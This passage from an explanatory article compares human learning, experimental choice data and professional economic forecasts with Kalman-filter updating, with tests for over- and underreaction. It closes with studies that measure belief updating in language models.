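Other experiments find that people's choices do depend on uncertainty. Tomov, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies*, scanned the brains of 31 people as they chose between options labeled "safe", which always paid the same amount, and "risky", which paid varying amounts around a fixed average. The researchers told participants how payoffs were distributed and calculated what an ideal observer would believe on each trial. With normally distributed payoffs and a fixed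 average, this is a Kalman filter with no process noise. They then fitted

chance of choosing option 1 = Φ(w₁V + w₂U + w₃V/T)

where V is the difference between the expected payoffs, U is the difference between the standard deviations of the two beliefs and T is a measure of the total uncertainty. Φ converts the sum to a probability, with 0 becoming 50%.

The estimates were 0.166 for w₁, 0.175 for w₂ and 0.005 for w₃, all clearly above zero. People therefore favored an extra point of uncertainty about as much as an extra point of expected payoff. If two options have the same expected payoff but one has a standard deviation 2 points higher, the model predicts a 64% chance that a person will choose the more uncertain one. That choice can be sensible because trying a poorly known option provides information for later choices.

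Aberg, Antle and Paz (2025), in *Estimation-uncertainty affects decisions with and without learning opportunities*, found that people avoided uncertainty instead of seeking it. Fifty people learned about pairs of options, one good and one bad, and then chose among the options again without feedback. The best-fitting model tracked payoffs with a Kalman filter and gave uncertainty a negative weight. In the later choices, people tended to avoid bad options they had seldom tried, and differences in expected payoff did not explain this. Two more datasets, with 100 people each, gave similar results. The filter estimates how uncertain each payoff is, but whether people should seek or avoid uncertainty depends on what they want and whether they can still learn.

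### The emulation theory

Some philosophers have used the filter to explain what it is for a brain to represent the world. *The emulation theory of representation* (Grush, 2004) again starts from the control of movement. When the brain sends a command to the arm, it also sends a copy to an internal model of the body, which Grush calls an *emulator*. The emulator predicts how the arm will move and what the movement should feel like. The actual sensations then serve as the observation in a correction step.

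The emulator can also run by itself. If the brain blocks the command to the muscles but still sends the copy to the emulator, the person imagines the movement. In the filter's terms, this is a series of prediction steps with a gain of zero. Grush explains visual imagery similarly, saying that the brain runs a model of what the person would see, and that in perception incoming signals correct this model. He suggests more briefly that reasoning, language and the understanding of other minds might also work this way.

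One objection is that outside motor control the filter is only a metaphor. In a study of reaching, a researcher can list the quantities in the state, estimate the noise and compare the observed gain with the optimal one. But nobody has said which numbers would make up the state, or what the observation noise would be, when someone works out why a friend is angry. Grush says that he discusses only how the estimate changes, and leaves out how the variance is updated and most of how the brain would set the gain. Without those parts, the theory describes a cycle of prediction and correction to which the optimality theorems do not apply.

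The theory is more than a metaphor because evidence could show it to be wrong. According to a note in *The emulation theory of representation*, it would count against the theory if people could mentally rotate an object without activity in the brain's motor areas. This tests for the emulator but not for the Kalman filter, since a brain that corrected its emulator by a fixed 30% of every error would also pass. To test the filter, researchers would have to check whether people rely more on their expectations as their senses become less reliable, and by the amount the filter predicts.

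### What a good fit shows about rationality

A Kalman filter's good fit to someone's learning is not enough to conclude that the person learns rationally, because researchers usually choose the values of Q, R and the starting variance P that make the filter fit best. Suppose a person's learning rate starts at 0.6 and settles at 0.3. For a random walk, a steady gain of K requires Q/R = K²/(1 − K), which is 0.13 here, and a first gain of 0.6 requires P/R to be about 1.4. These learning rates are optimal for someone who believes those ratios are correct. Learning rates that start at 0.9 and settle at 0.1 are also optimal for someone who believes that Q/R is 0.011 and P/R is about 9.

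Fitting the filter still leaves something to test. The beginning and end of the curve determine both ratios, and the filter then determines the values in between. The first person's next two learning rates should be 0.42 and 0.35, and values far from these would count against the filter. Van Beers could reject the filter in this way because no plausible noise levels reproduced both how quickly people corrected their first errors and how their later movements were related.

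When the filter fails to predict how people learn, researchers can make it fit by making it more flexible. In *Decreased Temporal Sensorimotor Adaptation Due to Perturbation-Induced Measurement Noise* (2019), people had to press a button earlier and earlier to make up for a growing delay. They adapted less than an ordinary filter predicted, and a filter whose observation noise grew with the delay fitted better. People may really find longer delays harder to judge, but the evidence for the extra noise was the same reduced adaptation it was supposed to explain. Measuring independently how precisely people judge each delay would settle the question.

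Several of the experiments above did fix some of the values independently:

| Experiment | Known without fitting the learning data | Fitted to behavior |
|---|---|---|
| van Beers | Sensory noise, from earlier studies and a control experiment | Planning noise, execution noise and starting uncertainty |
| He and colleagues, reaching directions | Visual noise, from a separate test | Learning rates only |
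| Jepma and colleagues, estimation task | Noise and drift in the numbers | Nothing, when comparing learning rates with the best ones |
| Tomov and colleagues | The distribution of payoffs, which participants also knew | Three weights that turn beliefs into choices |

Even when a filter fits a person's estimates well, the person may be responding to noise levels that differ from the true ones. A filter with a mistaken volatility fitted the adolescents' estimates well, but their learning rates were too high for numbers with a fixed average. Their updating may have been coherent given what they believed, but it was not accurate. A person can also depart from the ordinary filter for a good reason. Someone who ignores a 50-degree error in a reach, for example, may be right to suspect that somebody has tampered with the display.

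The strictest comparison with the Kalman filter has no free parameters. The experimenter sets how the quantity changes and how noisy the outcomes are, explains both to the participants, and measures the gain on every trial. The estimation task comes closest to this. People in that task lowered their learning rates as evidence accumulated, but both adults and adolescents still gave the latest number too much weight.

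## Whether professional forecasters revise this way

In an experiment, the researcher can set how noisy the evidence is and so calculate the gain a subject should use. An economist who forecasts inflation at a bank reads the official statistics, but she also talks to clients and watches the markets. Outsiders don't know all the evidence she has, so they can't calculate the gain she should have used. Researchers therefore test whether forecasts satisfy two consequences of Bayesian updating that hold whatever the evidence was.

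### Two tests that do not require the evidence

The first test compares a forecaster's revisions with her later errors, where an error is the outcome minus the forecast. If outcomes tend to exceed her forecast after she raises it, she raised it too little, and if they tend to fall short, she raised it too much. A rational forecaster would allow for any such pattern, so her revisions should not predict her errors. The Kalman filter passes this test because its gain makes its errors uncorrelated with the innovation, and therefore with the revision.

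The second test compares how far beliefs move with how much uncertainty falls. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) prove that a Bayesian's expected squared revision equals the expected fall in variance. For the thermometer with P = 20 and R = 5, the innovation has a variance of 25 and the gain is 0.8, so the expected squared revision is 0.8² × 25 = 16. The variance also falls by 16, from 20 to 4.

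A person who uses the wrong gain with this thermometer fails both tests:

| Gain used | Average error per degree of revision | Average squared revision | Fall in error variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 4 | 12 |
| 0.8 (correct) | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| 1.0 | −0.2 | 25 | 15 |

Someone who adopts each reading, with a gain of 1, overreacts. When they raise their estimate by 10 degrees, the true temperature is on average 2 degrees below the new estimate.

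For a yes-or-no question, the probability p fixes the variance at p(1 − p), so the second test needs only the probabilities. Suppose someone about to see two coin tosses gives two heads a probability of 25%. If the first toss is tails, the probability falls to 0 and the squared changes add up to 0.0625. If it is heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to 0 or 100%, so the squared changes add up to 0.3125. The average of the two sums is 0.1875, which equals 0.25 × 0.75. Augenblick and Rabin also prove that if a Bayesian starts at 50% and eventually learns the answer, the squared changes have at most a 5% chance of adding up to more than 2.69. Eight swings between 20% and 80% would exceed that total.

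They applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Beliefs moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified, and people who revised too much on one question tended to do so on others. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair came close to passing the test after the researchers removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

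Passing either test does not prove that a forecaster is good, because someone who overlooks important news can still revise correctly in response to the rest. The second test needs a variance, and many economic surveys collect only a best guess. Augenblick and Rabin show that any series of best guesses, however erratic, could come from a Bayesian if the possible outcomes are extreme enough. Most work on economic forecasts therefore uses the first test.

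### Why an average of rational forecasts can lag

Economists often apply the first test to the average of many forecasts, called the *consensus*. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015) showed in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process* that the consensus can fail the test even if every forecaster is rational.

Suppose each forecaster gets a private reading of a quantity x, with an independent error, and updates with the same gain K. Independent errors cancel in a large group, so the average reading is x. If the average forecast was M⁻ before the readings and is M afterwards, then

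average revision = M − M⁻ = K(x − M⁻)

average error = x − M = (1 − K)(x − M⁻)

Dividing the second line by the first gives

average error = [(1 − K)/K] × average revision

For example, suppose everyone expects a temperature of 70 degrees, the true temperature is 78 and K is 0.5. The average estimate rises by 4 degrees to 74, still 4 degrees too low. Each person is right to discount a single noisy reading, but the average of all the readings has almost no noise, so someone who saw it should use a gain close to 1.

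No individual can exploit this pattern using only their own revisions. A person whose thermometer shows 82 revises their estimate to 76 without knowing how much of the surprise is due to the temperature and how much to the thermometer. Over many occasions, the two sources of error balance, so the person's revisions do not predict their errors.

The relation also holds for forecasts of later periods. If a fixed share of the quantity carries over from one period to the next, both the revision and the error shrink by the same factor, and future shocks add only unpredictable error. A researcher can therefore estimate the coefficient (1 − K)/K by regressing average errors on average revisions, then calculate the gain K as 1/(1 + coefficient).

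### What the average forecasts show

The main American data come from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey now run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. In their 2010 working paper, Coibion and Gorodnichenko used its inflation forecasts from 1969 to 2010 and estimated a coefficient of 1.23, with a standard error of 0.50. When the average forecast rose by 1 percentage point, inflation was on average 1.23 points above the new forecast. This implies a gain of about 0.45, with a margin of error from about 0.3 to 0.8.

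Larger samples gave higher gains, about 0.7 with five economic variables and several forecast horizons, and about 0.6 with thirteen variables since 1981. In a separate survey of twelve countries, the coefficient ranged from 0.3 in Canada, which implies a gain of about 0.77, to almost 1 in Spain, which implies a gain of about 0.5.

The regression cannot show that forecasters use a Kalman filter, because a different model predicts the same relation. In 2002, Gregory Mankiw and Ricardo Reis proposed that people update only occasionally but become fully informed when they do. If 45% of forecasters update each quarter, the average forecast moves 45% of the way to the fully informed one, as it would if everyone had a gain of 0.45. Under this model, the inflation estimate implies that forecasters update every six to seven months on average.

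Other evidence favors noisy information. A forecaster who updates everything at once should produce the same coefficient for every variable, but Coibion and Gorodnichenko strongly reject this for the thirteen American variables. The gain in a Kalman filter can vary with how persistent a variable is and how noisy the news about it is. These two factors explained 20 to 30% of the differences across countries and variables.

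The implied gain also changed over time, roughly as the filter requires when Q changes. It rose during the volatile 1970s, peaked around 1983–84 and fell as the economy became calmer. It also rose after a few quarters of recession.

Forecasters might also hold back revisions to protect their reputations, since clients may distrust someone who keeps changing their forecast. A penalty for revising leads to the same regression equation. But Coibion and Gorodnichenko found similar patterns in household surveys and in expectations inferred from financial markets, where reputation should hardly matter. If reputation were the main cause, individual forecasters should underreact too.

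### Individuals overreact while the average underreacts

Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, ran the regression on individual forecasts as well as on averages. Their 22 series came from the Survey of Professional Forecasters and Blue Chip, a survey of about 40 financial institutions. A positive coefficient indicates underreaction and a negative one overreaction. The following examples are from the Survey of Professional Forecasters.

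| Forecast | Coefficient for the average | Coefficient for individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal GDP growth | 0.56 | −0.22 |
| Consumer price inflation | 0.29 | −0.19 |
| GDP price inflation | 1.41 | 0.18 |
| Unemployment | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| Three-month Treasury rate | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Ten-year Treasury rate | −0.02 | −0.19 |
| Federal government consumption | −0.43 | −0.59 |

The average forecast underreacted in 17 of the 22 series, significantly so at the 5% level in nine. Individual forecasters overreacted in 14, significantly so in eight. Noisy private information can explain why the average underreacts, but it cannot explain why individuals overreact if each forecaster uses the right gain.

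Individuals, however, underreacted when forecasting unemployment and short-term interest rates. For GDP price inflation, the series behind Coibion and Gorodnichenko's estimate of 1.23, the individual coefficient was not clearly different from zero. Their explanation therefore still fits the inflation forecasts they began with.

Bordalo and colleagues considered whether incentives or unusual shocks could produce the overreaction. Forecasters who want to stand out from their rivals might exaggerate their revisions, but the overreaction also appears in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which is anonymous. Large, rare shocks do not explain it either. In simulations with thick-tailed shocks, when forecasters updated correctly, their revisions did not predict their errors.

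### A filter that overshoots

To explain both patterns, Bordalo and colleagues modify the correction step:

m = m⁻ + (1 + θ)K(z − m⁻)

Here m⁻ is the prediction of an ordinary Kalman filter, and θ measures how much the person exaggerates the news. With θ = 0 this is the ordinary filter, and with θ = 0.5 the person reacts 50% too strongly. The variance is the same as in the ordinary filter. Each new forecast starts from the filter's prediction, not the person's own exaggerated one, so past exaggerations do not build up.

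The idea comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who proposed that people judge probability by *representativeness*, or how typical something seems. In the model, people give too much weight to possibilities that the news has made more likely. In the thermometer example, a reading of 78 should raise the estimate from 70 to 76.4. High temperatures are now more likely than before, so a person with θ = 0.5 gives them too much weight and ends at 79.6, above the reading.

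The average forecast can still underreact, because each forecaster exaggerates only their own news and does not see anyone else's. If K is 0.45 and θ is 0.5, each forecaster's gain is 0.675, which is too high for one noisy reading but too low for the average of everyone's readings. The average forecast underreacts as long as this gain, (1 + θ)K, is below 1.

Bordalo and colleagues estimated θ in three ways. Matching the size of forecast errors and revisions gave an average of 0.59, but this method did not allow negative values. Choosing one value for all the series gave 0.5. Calculating θ from each series' coefficient gave an average of 0.42, but this is heavily influenced by the estimate of 5.46 for federal government consumption. The other 21 estimates average about 0.15, and eight of the 22 are negative. The evidence for some overreaction is therefore stronger than the evidence that forecasters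 typically react 50% too much.

The model also predicts that individuals overreact less when a series is more persistent. Its formula for the individual coefficient is

−θ(1 + θ) / [(1 + θ)² + θ²ρ²]

where ρ is the share of the series that carries over to the next period. The data agree on the direction, with a correlation of 0.49 between persistence and the coefficient. But with θ = 0.5, raising ρ from 0.8 to 1 changes the predicted coefficient only from −0.31 to −0.30, while the observed coefficients range from −0.59 to 0.34. Persistence can't explain much of that range unless θ also differs between series.

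### Other explanations

A forecaster who follows the ordinary filter but misjudges the noise can also seem to overreact. In the earlier random walk, where the best gain is 0.5, a forecaster who thinks Q is 4 when it is 1 settles at a gain of 0.73, and the regression gives a coefficient of −0.28. An average of many such forecasters would still underreact, because 0.73 is below 1. People whose updating is coherent can therefore fail the first test.

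A gain above 1 would distinguish the two explanations, because no choice of Q and R can produce one when a person observes the quantity directly. Bordalo and colleagues point to the average forecast of federal government consumption, which overreacts, but the result falls just short of significance at the 5% level.

Sung considers *cognitive noise*, meaning random error in a person's own thinking. Suppose a forecaster's last estimate had a variance of 2 and the new data have an error variance of 2, but memory adds a further random error of variance 2 to the estimate. With no other information, the forecaster should treat the remembered figure as having a variance of 4, which raises the gain from 0.5 to 0.67. A researcher who measures the revision from the forecast on record will find a coefficient of −0.33, even though the forecaster is making sensible use of a poor memory.

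Forecasters may also avoid small revisions. In *Lumpy Forecasts*, Baley and Turén (2024) find that professionals change their inflation forecasts infrequently and by large amounts. They explain this with a model in which forecasters update their beliefs as Bayesians but face a fixed penalty for changing a published forecast, and also take the consensus into account. A forecaster using an ordinary Kalman filter would instead revise a little after almost every piece of news.

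A fixed cost of revising can make the average forecast lag, since some published forecasts are always out of date. It would not by itself make individuals overreact, because if forecasters publish their true belief whenever they revise, their errors after a revision should still be unpredictable. Unchanged forecasts were also rare in the quarterly data that Bordalo and colleagues used, at about 5% for GDP price inflation and 7% for consumer prices.

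Whether people overreact or underreact may depend on the strength of the evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found in an experiment and in betting and financial markets that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. In the filter's terms, their gain varies too little with the strength of the evidence. A single positive θ cannot represent this, because it raises every gain by the same proportion.

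### Errors in reported beliefs

People may update correctly but report their beliefs inaccurately. They may round a number, answer in a hurry or make a typing mistake. Random errors of this kind look like overreaction in both tests.

Suppose a person uses the correct gain with the thermometer but adds an independent random error, with a variance of 4, to each reported estimate. The errors before and after the reading add 8 to the expected squared revision, which rises from 16 to 24. The person's real uncertainty still falls by only 16, so their beliefs seem to move 50% too much. The first test also fails, because an error that makes the second report too high raises the revision and lowers the outcome relative to the forecast. The coefficient is then −4/24, or about −0.17, close to several of the estimates for professional forecasters.

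Bordalo and colleagues checked for this by pairing the revision for one quarter with the error for a different quarter, so that the same misreported number could not affect both. Individual forecasters still overreacted. The check rules out isolated slips as the cause, but not a passing mood that shifts all of a forecaster's figures at once.

Augenblick and Rabin calculated how much reporting error would be needed to explain the 20% excess movement among the geopolitical forecasters. A person whose true belief was 50% would often have to report anything from about 25% to 75%, which seems too wide a range to be explained by slips and rounding. If people's actual opinions fluctuate that much without new evidence, they are not updating rationally.

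Researchers can also estimate the reporting error and subtract it. *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for five language models that chose which chemistry and biology experiments to run. A separate language model estimated their beliefs from their written reasoning, which added noise. The correction works because an error in one report affects the changes before and after it in opposite directions, as an instrument error does in the readings of a random walk. For a simulated Bayesian with noisy reports, the correction reduced the apparent excess movement from 0.024 per step to a value indistinguishable from zero. The five language models still overreacted after the correction.

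The correction may also remove some real overreaction, because a person who overreacts to one piece of news and returns to a sensible estimate at the next step leaves the same pattern of opposite changes. In such cases, the overreaction measured after the correction is more likely to be an underestimate. Economic surveys often contain several successive forecasts for the same quarter, so researchers could apply a similar correction to professional forecasts.

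### A Kalman filter fitted to language models

Wang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Expectation Signals*, fitted a "behavioral Kalman filter" to 720 answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, which newer models have since superseded. The models played a household or a chief executive who expected growth of 3% and then received good or bad news, always of 5%, about their own finances and about GDP. When GPT-4o played a household, its estimated weights were 0.48 on the prior, 0.65 on the personal news and 0.54 on GDP, a total of 1.67. Wang and Liu treat any total other than one as irrational because their observation equation sets H to [1, 1], which treats both pieces of news as direct readings of the household's income growth. But GDP growth is not a direct reading of one household's income growth, and Wang and Liu describe the personal news as an *unexpected* change. If both pieces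 of news are surprises, they are already innovations, and a rational person would give the prior a weight of one and add something for the news, so the total would exceed one. The experiment also cannot measure the weight on the prior, because the prior was 3% in every trial. The figure of 0.48 means only that the average answer was about 1.4%. GPT-4o's uneven response to good and bad news is more informative. Two pieces of bad news lowered its forecast by about 8 points, while two pieces of good news raised it by only 4. A Kalman filter with fixed gains would respond equally to both.
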